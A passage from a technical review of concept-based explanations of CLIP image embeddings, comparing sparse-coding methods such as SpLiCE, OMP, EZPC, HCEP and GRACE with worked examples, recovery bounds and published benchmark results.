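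The cosine similarity between the concept and the image is a more natural starting point for such a calibration, because adding other concepts to the dictionary, even synonyms, does not change it. In the running example, "puppy" has a similarity of 0.72 but a weight of 0. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses this similarity as the amount of a concept in an embedding, though it still isn't a probability.

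### Contributions to a class score

CLIP scores a class by taking the dot product of the image embedding with the class's text vector t_k. When the embedding is written as a weighted sum of concept vectors, the score becomes a sum of contributions, one from each concept. Doubling a concept's weight doubles its contribution to a given class's score relative to the other contributions, and a concept with zero weight contributes nothing. This is the strongest argument for reading the weights as influence on the prediction.

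The contribution also depends on the class. SpLiCE's rebuilt embedding is σ(σ(Cw) + μ_img), where σ rescales a vector to length 1 and μ_img is the image mean. Let n be the length of Cw and N the length of σ(Cw) + μ_img. The score for class k is then

(1/nN) [w_1(t_k · c_1) + … + w_m(t_k · c_m)] + (t_k · μ_img)/N

The factor 1/nN is the same for every concept and every class, as long as the image and its weights stay the same. The last term comes from the image mean and belongs to no concept. Apart from these, the contribution of concept j to class k is

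w_j (t_k · c_j)

Suppose the class is "seashore" and its text vector has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with "dog" and 0.9 with "beach". Then "dog" contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the score and "beach" contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. "Beach" contributes six times as much, even though "dog" has the larger weight.

A concept can contribute a lot to one class's score without deciding the prediction, because the classifier compares classes. Suppose the closest rival is "lakeside", with similarities of 0.05 to "dog" and 0.85 to "beach". The two concepts then contribute 0.03 and 0.34 to its score. "Dog" adds 0.03 more to the score for "seashore" than to the score for "lakeside", and "beach" adds only 0.02 more, so "dog" matters slightly more for this choice. An explanation of why the model chose one class over another should use these differences.

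The rebuilt embedding also leaves out the residual, which can affect the score of the original embedding. Write z_img for the embedding before centring and L for its distance from the image mean. Then z_img = μ_img + L(Cw + r), and CLIP's own score is

t_k · z_img = t_k · μ_img + L[w_1(t_k · c_1) + … + w_m(t_k · c_m) + t_k · r]

The term t_k · r is the part of the score that the named concepts do not explain. Interpretable Basis Decomposition reports it alongside the concepts, and a SpLiCE explanation of a prediction could do the same. But the equation holds for any dictionary and any weights, even random ones, because the residual makes up the difference. The fact that the terms add up to the score is therefore not evidence that the model uses the concepts.

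If a trained classifier takes the sparse code as input, the classifier's coefficients replace t_k · c_j. In the 2023 aircraft-carrier example from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, sorting the concepts by weight times coefficient would move "originated in Sussex, England" down the list, because its large weight would be multiplied by a coefficient near zero.

### Decomposing the image and the class together

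A 2026 method, EZPC, builds the class into the explanation from the start. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, learn one vector a_j for each concept and apply it to both the image and the class label. The score for class k is

(z · a_1)(t_k · a_1) + … + (z · a_m)(t_k · a_m)

where z is the ordinary, uncentred image embedding. Each product is the contribution of one concept, and the products add up exactly to the score that the method uses for classification. For a concept to contribute much, both the image and the label must respond to it strongly. Two negative responses also give a positive product, however, so a concept can support a class that it points away from.

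The vectors a_j start as the text embeddings of concepts that GPT-3 listed for each dataset, and training adjusts them with two losses. The first penalises movement away from the original text embeddings, and the second penalises differences between the class probabilities of the new score and those of CLIP. A balancing factor sets how much the second loss counts. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes, raising this factor from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy on the training classes from 0.377 to 0.699, close to CLIP's 0.706. At a factor of 100, the explanations began to include unrelated concepts.

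This trade-off arises because many different explanations can add up to the same scores. If the vectors a_j are the columns of a matrix A, the score is z · (AAᵀt_k), which depends on A only through AAᵀ. Multiplying A on the right by any rotation matrix leaves AAᵀ and every class score unchanged, but it changes the contributions of the individual concepts. Only the first loss, which keeps the vectors near their text embeddings, links each contribution to the concept it is named after.

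Ozdemir and colleagues call EZPC's explanations faithful by construction. They are faithful to EZPC's own score, which only approximates CLIP's. The approximation was good on ImageNet-100, where EZPC reached 0.682 on a combined measure of accuracy on training classes and new classes, against 0.693 for CLIP. On the full ImageNet dataset, EZPC reached 0.481 and CLIP 0.530. EZPC's explanations are also not sparse, because all 4,751 concepts in its ImageNet vocabulary can contribute to a score. A reader sees only the largest contributions.

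### Shrinkage and units

The Lasso's weights are distorted even as a measure of reconstruction. In the running example, a penalty of λ = 0.2 lowers the weights of "dog" and "beach" from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4, so their ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5. This bias, which statisticians call shrinkage, affects small weights proportionally more. A concept whose weight would be 0.3 without the penalty gets 0.1, and one whose weight would be 0.2 gets zero.

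The Lasso penalty lowers all the weights equally only when the selected concepts are at right angles. If two selected concepts have a cosine similarity of ρ and no overlap with the others, each of their weights falls by λ/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, that is about 0.105, while the weight of a concept with no overlap falls by the full 0.2. Suppose an embedding is exactly 0.48 times "beach" plus 0.45 times each of two such near-synonyms for "dog". The Lasso gives "beach" a weight of 0.28 and each synonym 0.345, so "beach" goes from having the largest weight to the smallest. Refitting the selected concepts without the penalty would restore the original weights here. Orthogonal matching pursuit includes this refit, but SpLiCE does not.

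Comparing weights across images is even harder because they have no natural unit. Suppose one photograph has the code "dog 0.6, beach 0.4" and another has only "dog 0.4", with a large residual. By raw weight, dog scores higher in the first photograph. As a share of the total weight, it scores higher in the second, at 100 per cent compared with 60. Rescaling the sums to length 1 gives dog weights of 0.83 and 1, so the second photograph again scores higher. For the car photographs, Bhalla and colleagues plotted shares of the total weight and noted that this axis has no meaningful unit or scale.

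SpLiCE rescales the centred embeddings to length 1, which removes another possible unit for the weights. A photograph that differs slightly from the average then gets the same code as one that differs strongly in the same direction. Multiplying each photograph's weights by the discarded length would at least put all photographs on one scale.

### Deleting concepts from the code

Deleting a concept and seeing how predictions change is a more direct test of whether the concept affects them. Bhalla and colleagues did this on the celebrity faces of CelebA, using two tasks, detecting glasses and classifying gender. In the zero-shot version, they set the weights on "eyewear" or "glasses" to zero and classified the rebuilt embeddings. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the sparse codes and edited the probe's coefficients for these concepts.

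They repeated the experiment on Waterbirds, where misleading backgrounds make classifiers perform poorly on waterbirds photographed on land. This time they deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and all two-word phrases containing "forest". The table gives the accuracies.

| Dataset and classifier | Task or group | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, zero-shot | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.69 |
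| CelebA, zero-shot | Gender | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| CelebA, probe | Glasses | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, probe | Gender | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Waterbirds, probe | Landbirds on land | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Waterbirds, probe | Waterbirds on land | 0.48 | 0.60 |

On CelebA, the deletion hurt the glasses task much more than the gender task, so it did not simply ruin the code. The names are therefore at least roughly right, because much of the information about glasses is in the entries called "glasses" and "eyewear", and classifiers that work from the code use it. Guessing would give 0.5 if both answers were equally common, so the zero-shot result of 0.69 suggests that other entries still carry some of this information. As a control, deleting unrelated concepts with similar weights would show how much of the drop comes from losing any large part of the sum.

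The Waterbirds result is more impressive, because we wouldn't expect a deletion that only damaged the code to improve accuracy on the hardest group. The weights also show why the probe relied on the background. In the training photographs, the average weight on "bamboo" was 28 times higher for landbirds (0.0196) than for waterbirds (0.0007). In the test photographs, the averages were 0.010 and 0.008, so the shortcut no longer worked. The probe relied on the difference between the two classes, which the weights of a single photograph can't reveal.

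The effect of deleting a concept can also differ from the concept's contribution, even in sign. In the "seashore" example, if we ignore the image mean, the sum has length 0.72. Contributions of 0.06 from "dog" and 0.36 from "beach" therefore give a score of 0.58 after the sum is rescaled to length 1. Deleting "dog" and rescaling again raises the score to 0.90. The score rises even though "dog" contributed positively, because "dog" also added to the length by which the sum is divided.

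### Deleting concepts from the original embedding

The CelebA and Waterbirds deletions don't show that the original model uses these concepts. The probes are new classifiers that Bhalla and colleagues trained on sparse codes, so their behaviour isn't evidence about a classifier trained on the full embeddings. The zero-shot test uses CLIP's class vectors, but it replaces the image embedding with a rebuilt one that lacks the residual, so the residual's information about glasses is missing both before and after the deletion. Rebuilding alone lowered zero-shot accuracy on glasses from 0.91 to 0.88.

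For other models, the replacement can do far more harm. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared ways to delete concepts from the embeddings of several image classifiers in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They used linear maps to translate each embedding into CLIP's space and back. With VGG19, an older image network, SpLiCE often changed the prediction before they had deleted anything, so they dropped SpLiCE for that network. A deletion test can't be interpreted if the prediction changes when nothing is deleted. However, their vocabulary for VGG19 had only 200 concepts, and a larger one might have reproduced the embeddings better.

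Their own method starts from the original embedding and makes the smallest change that brings the dot product with each deleted concept to zero and keeps the dot products with all other concepts as they were. The edited embedding is

z′ = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − s)

Here s contains the desired dot products, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. If nothing is deleted, s equals Cᵀz and the embedding, including its residual, stays the same.

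This precision causes problems when concepts overlap. In the running example, deleting "dog" while keeping the dot product with "puppy" at 0.72 gives z′ = (0, 1.65, 0.6). This vector is longer than 1 and points in a very different direction from z. There may be no real photograph with an embedding like it, so a changed prediction might be due to the strange input rather than to the loss of "dog". With thousands of concepts in 512 dimensions, it is generally impossible to change one dot product and keep all the others. Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts.

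Canizales and colleagues also delete several concepts at once, because more than one set of concepts can be enough to support a prediction. If either "harbour" or "sea" is enough for a model to recognise a ship, deleting only one doesn't change the prediction, so each looks unimportant, but deleting both changes it. They therefore search for abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all others are deleted, and contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets whose deletion changes the prediction. A single weight per concept can't represent either kind of set. But one image can have hundreds or thousands of these sets, so the method reports the ones that occur most often across many images.

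### Significance tests for concepts

A concept can also look important by accident, for example because it happens to correlate with another concept in a small dataset. Significance tests limit how often this happens. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, do so with artificial copies of the concepts. They first record the value of every concept in many images. For each concept they generate a knockoff, a fake version that has the same correlations with the other concepts but that they create without looking at the class labels. They then fit one linear model to predict the class from the real and fake concepts together, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. The score of concept j is

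W_j = |coefficient of the real concept| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

An irrelevant concept is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. The method selects all concepts with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

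This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant concepts among those selected, at or below q. The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs accurately imitate the real concepts.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on CelebA with artificial class labels, so they knew which concepts mattered. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below the limit of q = 0.1. Without knockoffs, selecting every concept with a nonzero coefficient exceeded that limit in most cases, so a penalty that produces zeros doesn't by itself protect against false discoveries. The result doesn't transfer directly to SpLiCE, which uses the Lasso to reconstruct one embedding rather than predict a label, but SpLiCE doesn't guarantee a limit on false discoveries either.

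A concept can pass the test without being important in the everyday sense. The knockoff method counts a concept as irrelevant only if its true coefficient is exactly zero, and nearly everything has some slight connection with the label. With standard ways of learning the concepts, the method selected more than 80 per cent of them. For coloured handwritten digits, it selected colour and brightness, although neither determines which digit it is. Xu and colleagues had to add a sparsity penalty to the concept learning itself to get short lists.

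Knockoffs have another limitation as explanations of a model, since the linear model predicts the class from the concepts and the original classifier plays no part. Teneggi and Sulam test the original classifier's output instead. Their tests take the form of a betting game that starts with one unit of money. To test whether a class score depends on "beach", they take two images, swap the beach values between them, and bet that the real pairs of score and beach value look different from the swapped ones. The money after round t is

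K_t = K_(t−1) (1 + v_tκ_t)

where v_t is the fraction staked and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the score does not depend on the beach, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 5 per cent. Reaching 20 is therefore significant evidence of dependence. Strong dependence usually gets there in fewer rounds, so the number of rounds also gives a ranking.

This basic test measures association, and a concept can be associated with the score without contributing to it. Suppose the class vector for "dog" is at right angles to the vector for "grass". Grass then contributes nothing to the dog score, but if dogs often stand on grass, images with grass will still tend to have higher dog scores. Teneggi and Sulam prove that a zero dot product and statistical independence are not equivalent in three or more dimensions. They therefore add a conditional test, which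 checks whether a concept provides information about the score beyond what the other concepts provide. For example, "stick" may be associated with the dog score but add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known.

Another test, like a SpLiCE explanation, applies to a single image. It samples one set of embeddings that match the image on some chosen concepts, and another set that also match it on the concept being tested. If the classifier's scores differ between the two sets, the concept matters for this image. On photographs of birds, the concepts that passed this test agreed well with human annotations of what was visible, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. However, the test used the annotations as the concept values, so it did not depend on CLIP's ability to recognise features such as an orange bill.

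The evidence for the tests over whole populations is weaker. For each of ten animal classes, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten attributes that the animal has and ten that it lacks, and counted the ten highest-ranked attributes as important. The F1 score was 0.65 for the basic test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a linear model trained on the concepts. Choosing ten of the twenty at random would give 0.5 on average. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a classifier may use an attribute that the animal lacks, for example as evidence against the class.

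These tests need many images, and the conditional ones also need a way to sample realistic concept values or embeddings. This limits Teneggi and Sulam to about 20 concepts at a time. SpLiCE can search 15,000 concepts for every photograph but doesn't provide an error rate. One could use SpLiCE to shortlist concepts from one set of photographs and then test them on another set, so that the same chance patterns don't influence both steps.

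## When the selected concepts can be trusted

The regression returns one set of concepts, but it doesn't show whether another set would have fitted almost as well, or whether a slightly different crop of the photograph would have produced different concepts. Both depend mainly on how similar the concept vectors are to one another.

### Coherence and the classical guarantee

In the early 2000s, signal-processing researchers worked out when a fast method is certain to find the right sparse code. Suppose that an embedding is exactly a weighted sum of K concept vectors, all of length 1. The coherence of the dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different concept vectors. If

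K < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then no other code with K or fewer concepts reproduces the embedding, and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) finds the right one. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights under an exact fit also finds it, and that is what the Lasso does as its penalty approaches zero.

For OMP, the proof takes only a few lines. Let w be the largest absolute weight among the K true concepts. The dot product of that concept with the embedding has a size of at least w − (K − 1)μw, because each of the other true concepts can cancel at most μw of it. For a concept outside the true set, the dot product is at most Kμw. OMP therefore starts with a true concept if

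1 − (K − 1)μ > Kμ

which is the condition above in another form. After the refit, the residual is again a weighted sum of the same K concepts, so the argument repeats until OMP has found them all.

At μ = 0.9, SpLiCE's limit for near-duplicates, the bound is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only explanations with a single concept. Centring may lower the highest similarity to about 0.7, which raises the bound to 1.21, but the guarantee still covers only one concept. To cover two, μ has to be below 1/3.

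A better vocabulary would not help much. The Welch bound, from 1974, gives the lowest coherence that m vectors in n dimensions can have:

μ ≥ √[(m − n) / (n(m − 1))]

For 15,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.043.

| Dictionary | Coherence | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Words with similarities up to 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The same words after centring, roughly | 0.7 | 1 |
| 15,000 random directions, typically | 0.25 | 2 |
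| The lowest coherence the Welch bound allows | 0.043 | 12 |

Even an ideal dictionary of this size would cover only the shortest of the 10- to 30-concept explanations that Bhalla and colleagues recommend. A dictionary of English words could not be ideal, because words with related meanings have similar vectors.

### Why failing the guarantee is not failure

The guarantee allows for the worst case, in which every wrong concept overlaps as much as possible with every right one. A single pair of near-synonyms in the vocabulary, such as "sofa" and "couch", raises μ for all images, including those that show neither. Their overlap has no bearing on whether the regression can find "dog" and "beach".

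Tropp's exact recovery condition, from 2004, instead depends on which concepts are the true ones. For each concept outside the true set, we find the weights with which the true concepts best approximate it, then add up the absolute values of those weights. If the total is below 1 for every outside concept, OMP recovers any exact weighted sum of the true concepts.

In the running example, the dictionary contains dog = (1, 0, 0), puppy = (0.9, 0.436, 0) and beach = (0, 0, 1). Its coherence is 0.9, so the classical guarantee covers only one concept. But if the true concepts are "dog" and "beach", the best approximation of the remaining concept, "puppy", is 0.9 times "dog" plus 0 times "beach". These weights total 0.9, which is below 1, so OMP is certain to recover every exact sum of "dog" and "beach". The other two pairs in this dictionary also meet this condition.

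The condition fails when an outsider lies between two true concepts. Suppose "birthday" and "party" are at right angles, and the phrase "birthday party" has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction halfway between them. The best approximation of the phrase then gives each word a weight of 0.60, for a total of 1.20. If an image is an equal mixture of the two words, OMP picks the phrase first, because the phrase has a similarity of 0.85 to the image and each word has only 0.71. SpLiCE's pruning doesn't remove the phrase, because it only removes such phrases when the similarity is above 0.9. Few readers would object to "birthday party" here, but OMP would pick an unrelated word in the same way if it lay between two correct ones.

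Checking Tropp's condition requires knowing the true concepts, which the regression is supposed to find. One can still check whether the returned set satisfies the condition. If it does, OMP would find this set again for an embedding that was an exact weighted sum of its members.

Real embeddings, however, are never exact sums. In the easiest case, an image contains a single concept. If the nearest other concept vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that concept, the two are about 26 degrees apart. The true concept is then certain to be the closest one only if the image embedding lies within 13 degrees of it, which requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.975 with that one concept. In the *SCoCCA* experiments, SpLiCE's entire weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with the image embedding. So for real photographs, theory doesn't guarantee that the selected words are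 the right ones, and tests are needed to check them.

### A slightly different photograph

The image embedding in the running example was z = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Suppose the dog turns its head and the embedding becomes (0.78, 0.18, 0.6). The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with an average of about 0.3 for two unrelated photographs. The similarity with "dog" falls from 0.80 to 0.780, and the similarity with "puppy" rises from 0.72 to 0.7805.

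| Image and method | dog | puppy | beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, OMP with two concepts | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Changed, OMP with two concepts | 0 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Original, Lasso with λ = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Changed, Lasso with λ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

OMP now picks "puppy" first, by a margin of 0.0005, and "dog" disappears from the explanation. "Puppy" and "beach" fit the changed image only slightly better than "dog" and "beach", leaving a residual of length 0.178 instead of 0.180. The explanation shows only the selected concepts, so a reader can't tell that "dog" would have fit almost as well.

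The Lasso keeps "dog" but splits its weight between "dog" and "puppy". This moves "beach" from second place to first, although its own weight hasn't changed. The terms for "dog" and "puppy" add up to a vector of length 0.60, the same length as the original "dog" term, so the dog contributes as much to the embedding as before. Anyone who ranks concepts by weight would wrongly conclude that the photograph now mainly shows a beach.

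The Lasso weights at least change gradually. As the second coordinate of the image grows from zero, the weight of "puppy" stays at zero until the coordinate reaches about 0.05, then rises while the weight of "dog" falls. With OMP, the weight of "puppy" jumps from 0 to 0.78 when it overtakes "dog".

How often does the Lasso split a weight, and how often does one word take everything? Let two concepts have a cosine similarity of ρ with each other and no overlap with the rest of the selected set, and let s be the higher of their two similarities to the image. From the optimality rule for the Lasso, it follows that both get a positive weight only if their similarities to the image differ by less than

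(s − λ)(1 − ρ)

With s = 0.8, λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, the two words share the weight if their difference is below 0.06. The difference was 0.08 for the original image, so "dog" took all the weight. It is 0.0005 for the changed image, so the two words share the weight. The threshold is smaller for closer synonyms. At ρ = 0.99 it is 0.006, and a difference that small may only reflect how often each word occurred in CLIP's training captions.

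### Equally good proxies

The same problem occurs in regressions on ordinary data. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) studies an outcome that depends on an unmeasured quantity, for which several highly correlated variables are equally good proxies. It proves that the Lasso typically selects one of the proxies. The choice is close to random because it depends on the noise in the sample. An image embedding involves no sampling, so the same photograph always gets the same code. But a crop, a change of brightness or a different CLIP model can shift the similarities by a few thousandths, which is enough to change which of several close synonyms is selected.

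Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, is the best-known remedy for unstable selection. It runs the Lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that the Lasso selects in a large share of the runs. For a photograph, one could instead run the Lasso on many slightly different crops and keep the concepts it selects for nearly all of them, because those concepts do not depend on the exact framing.

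Near-synonyms can make this procedure miss a concept because the selections are divided among them. If "dog" is selected in half of the crops, "puppy" in the other half, and "beach" in all of them, a threshold of 60 per cent keeps only "beach", even though every run selected a word for the dog. Faletto and Bien prove that stability selection can drop all the proxies for a signal in this way, even when the plain Lasso would have kept one. They group highly correlated variables in advance and count the selection of any member as a selection of the group.

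Grouping also makes the weights more stable. In the running example, "dog" and "puppy" together have a weight of 0.60 in the original image and 0.61 in the changed one, so the group stays ahead of "beach" in both. However, the explanation can no longer distinguish a puppy from a grown dog. Somebody also has to decide where a group ends, which is hard for words because "dog" is close to "puppy", "puppy" to "kitten" and "kitten" to "cat".

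The Stable Lasso (2025) gives each variable its own penalty, which is lower for variables that rank high in predictive power after an adjustment for correlation. In the example, a penalty of 0.26 on "puppy" and 0.2 on the other words would keep "puppy" out of both explanations. But the ranking has to be more stable than the selection it is meant to correct. With a single image, both would come from the same 512 numbers, and "puppy" ranks first in the changed image.

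Even with these remedies, a word that is selected consistently can be wrong. If the dictionary has no entry for the red-breasted merganser, the regression may return "duck" and "red" for every crop of the photograph.

### Using the relations between concepts

The methods so far treat the vocabulary as a list of unrelated vectors. But people know that a cat is an animal and not a vehicle, so an explanation with both "animal" and "vehicle" for a photograph of one cat must contain an error. Nguyen and colleagues use this knowledge in their tree search, Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP). It always selects a single path through the tree, such as "animal", "mammal", "cat", so it can't select both "animal" and "vehicle".

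The theoretical argument for HCEP uses Tropp's condition, which depends on the largest total for any concept outside the correct set. Restricting the search to part of the tree leaves fewer such concepts, so the largest total either falls or stays the same. Some sets that fail the condition in the full dictionary therefore pass it in the restricted one. However, the argument assumes that the search is already on the right path. If the search takes a wrong branch, the restriction excludes the correct concepts and makes recovery impossible. HCEP's beam search reduces this risk.

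HCEP also has trouble with categories that have exactly two children. It computes each parent's vector as the average of its children's, so if the children are a and b, the parent is (a + b)/2. The two differences in the dictionary are then (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which point in opposite directions. The published algorithm ranks candidates by the absolute value of their similarity to the residual and allows negative weights, so it can't distinguish the two children at that step. It could give an image of a the path to b with a negative weight. If the children have children of their own, the next level may break the tie, but at the bottom of the tree the tie remains unless negative weights are disallowed.

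In their first experiment, Nguyen and colleagues generated artificial embeddings from a tree with seven levels and three branches at each category. This gave 3,280 vectors in 50 dimensions, with 10,935 samples to decompose. Because they built the samples, they knew the correct path for each. HCEP recovered more of the correct concepts than OMP, and a larger share of the concepts it selected were correct.

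The same result held on real photographs, using a large version of CLIP. For ImageNet and its ten-class subset ImageNette, the tree came from WordNet, a dictionary of English that arranges nouns from general to specific. For CIFAR-100, a language model generated the tree. The vector for each class was the average embedding of its photographs. On all three datasets, the concepts HCEP selected matched the correct path better than those selected by a concept bottleneck model, by OMP, or by a search that picks the nearest category at each level. When training images were plentiful, HCEP classified images about as accurately as the other methods. With few images per class on ImageNet, it was the most accurate of the interpretable methods.

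The comparison comes from the paper that proposed HCEP, and it uses OMP on the same dictionary rather than SpLiCE. Its design also favours HCEP, because the correct answer is always a path in the tree and only HCEP and the nearest-category search have to return one. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing the tree, which seems considerable, at least for photographs with one main object.

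The tree is much less suitable for an image of a dog on a beach. HCEP assumes that all the true concepts in an image lie on one path through the tree, but "dog" and "beach" are on different branches. The explanation can name the dog at every level from "animal" down to the breed, but it can't include the beach. HCEP also depends on the quality of the tree and assumes that the image belongs to one of the classes at the bottom. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a large residual could flag unusual members of a class, such as a cat with three legs.

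To name each difference vector, the researchers asked a language model to summarise the phrases whose text embeddings were closest to it. The model described the difference from "bear" to "polar bear" as "thick matte white fur blending with snow". The ten closest phrases included "White cue ball" and "White coat with lemon markings", so the vector may represent little more than whiteness, and the summary makes it sound more specific than it is.

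*From Weights to Concepts* uses a looser relation between concepts. Its algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), prefers words that resemble the ones it has already chosen. "Coherent" here means that the words belong together, and has nothing to do with the coherence μ of a dictionary. COMP adds a bonus to OMP's usual score:

score of concept j = c_j · r + λ × (average similarity of c_j to the concepts already selected)

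In this formula, λ sets the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the Lasso's penalty. The paper applies COMP to directions in the parameters of CLIP's attention heads, the parts of the image encoder that move information between regions of the picture. A language model rated how well the words chosen for each direction belonged together, on a scale from 1 to 5. Taking the words most similar to the direction gave coherent sets that fit it poorly, while OMP without negative weights gave less coherent sets that fit it well. COMP fell between the two on both measures. For example, it described one direction with "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background".

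Such a list is easy to understand, but agreement among its words is weak evidence that they are correct, because the algorithm selected them partly for agreeing. *From Weights to Concepts* offers better evidence from a test on Waterbirds, the dataset with misleading backgrounds. A language model used the explanations to identify the directions that concerned backgrounds. Removing these raised CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1. The explanations must therefore have contained some information about what the directions do.

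The similarity bonus could make explanations of whole photographs worse. A direction inside the model may well have a single theme, but a photograph's explanation may need dissimilar concepts, such as "dog" and "beach". For example, suppose an image with a faint beach has the embedding z = (0.97, 0, 0.24), and λ = 0.3, one of the values in the paper. After selecting "dog", the algorithm gives "puppy" a score of 0.27, all from the bonus, and "beach" a score of 0.24. It selects "puppy", but the refit gives it a weight of zero because it adds nothing to the fit. Ordinary OMP would have selected "beach" and reproduced the embedding exactly.

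### Weight on one concept or on many

Peirone and colleagues trace SpLiCE's fragility to the fact that it solves a separate regression for each image. Their alternative, GRACE, learns from a whole collection of images or videos how to assign the weights. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and every concept in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply each similarity by a number between 0 and 1 from a small trained network, which can turn down redundant words.
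3. Convert the results into positive weights that add up to 1.

Training pushes each weighted sum to be closer to its own embedding than to the other embeddings, and any two sums to be as similar to each other as their embeddings are. It does not force a sum to reproduce its embedding. Other terms in the training objective favour a few large weights, and similar weights for items with the same category label.

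The evidence against SpLiCE comes from videos. Peirone and colleagues adapted SpLiCE to video embeddings and found that it puts most of the weight on its first few concepts. They then took pairs of similar videos, deleted a concept from the weights, rescaled the rest and measured the videos' similarity again. The similarity fell sharply with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE. They show this only for a few selected pairs and give no average over the dataset.

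A drop of this kind also follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose that two videos have identical codes, and that a concept with a share p of the total weight is deleted from one of them. After rescaling, the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes is 2p. For the original image in the running example, deleting "dog" removes a share of 0.6, so the difference is 1.2 out of a possible 2. For the changed image, deleting the largest concept, "beach", removes a share of about 0.4, so the difference is only about 0.8. By this test, the code that splits the dog between two near-synonyms is more robust, although it is the worse explanation. The test measures how concentrated the weights are, and a picture that shows one thing should have a concentrated code.

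GRACE is robust partly because its explanations are long. With its full video vocabulary of 2,139 words, the 50 words with the largest weights account for only 73 per cent of the total weight.

The trained network seems to reduce repetition. Peirone and colleagues sorted the 15,000 LAION concepts into 120 groups of related words and counted how many groups appeared among the 25 strongest concepts of an image class. The median was 16 with the network's correction in the second step and 9 without it. They also tried removing near-synonyms, which make the selection unstable, from the video vocabulary. Keeping 343 of the 2,139 words put practically all the weight on the top 50, but it also lost distinctions that people care about, and the explanations agreed less well with human judgement. The correlation, described below, fell from 0.563 to 0.514, and to 0.421 with only 79 words.

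These correlations come from ConVisBench, a collection of 610 video pairs. People rated how similar the videos in each pair were in five respects, such as location or main subject. The researchers then used a rank correlation, which has a maximum of 1, to check whether videos with more similar concept weights were also rated as more similar.

| Respect | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Main action | 0.513 | 0.540 |
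| Main subjects | 0.477 | 0.609 |
| Main objects | 0.621 | 0.586 |
| Location | 0.437 | 0.563 |
| Order of actions | 0.495 | 0.516 |
| Average | 0.509 | 0.563 |

This comparison is better evidence than the deletions because it covers the whole dataset and uses an outside standard. GRACE agrees better with people overall, especially on subjects and locations, while SpLiCE agrees better on objects. However, the comparison comes from the GRACE paper, which used a different distance measure for each method's weights, so the measures may explain some of the difference. A high correlation also doesn't confirm that individual words are right, because two kitchen videos would still get similar codes if a method called every kitchen a "laboratory".

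### Words that do not belong

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* gives examples in which SpLiCE returns words the paper calls irrelevant. For a photograph of a person holding a laptop, SpLiCE returned "protester" (0.061), "rooftop" (0.041), "chimney" (0.038), "hvac" (0.033) and "roofing" (0.030). Four of the five words relate to roofs, which suggests a common cause. Perhaps the person is sitting on a roof, or something in the background resembles one and the regression selected four words for it. In either case, the list names the setting and leaves out the laptop, and a reader may trust the four words too much because they are consistent with one another.

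The paper's own method replaces the regression with a mixture model. It treats image embeddings as points on a sphere that form clusters, and describes each cluster by a central direction m_k, a concentration κ_k and a share π_k of all the images. The probability density of an embedding u in cluster k is proportional to

exp(κ_k m_k · u)

The explanation of an image gives the probability that it belongs to each cluster, and each cluster is labelled with frequent keywords. For the image of the person with the laptop, the cluster labelled "laptop, computer, table, people, man" has a probability of 99.66 per cent.

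The paper compares the methods by how well their words match those in human captions. It embeds both sets of words and measures the distance from each word to its nearest counterpart in the other set. The score is 1 minus the largest of these distances. The mixture model scored 0.673, compared with 0.655 for SpLiCE, and was about 13 times as fast.

The difference is small and depends on how many keywords each cluster has. The mixture model's reported score uses ten. With five, its score is 0.657, practically the same as SpLiCE's, and with three it is 0.644, which is lower than SpLiCE's. The mixture model also has an advantage because it was fitted to COCO's validation images and scored on the same dataset, while SpLiCE's vocabulary came from general web captions. The measure counts only the worst match, which is a reasonable standard for trust, but it means that one stray word can lower a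 method's score as much as four.

The mixture model's labels also contain stray words. For a street scene, it gives 34.5 per cent to a cluster labelled "street, sign, scissors". With 500 clusters and 5,000 validation images, a cluster has ten images on average, so a few unusual captions may be enough to put an odd word on its label. Every later image in that cluster then gets the same word. This repetition makes the error easier to find and correct than SpLiCE's mistakes, which can differ from one photograph to the next.

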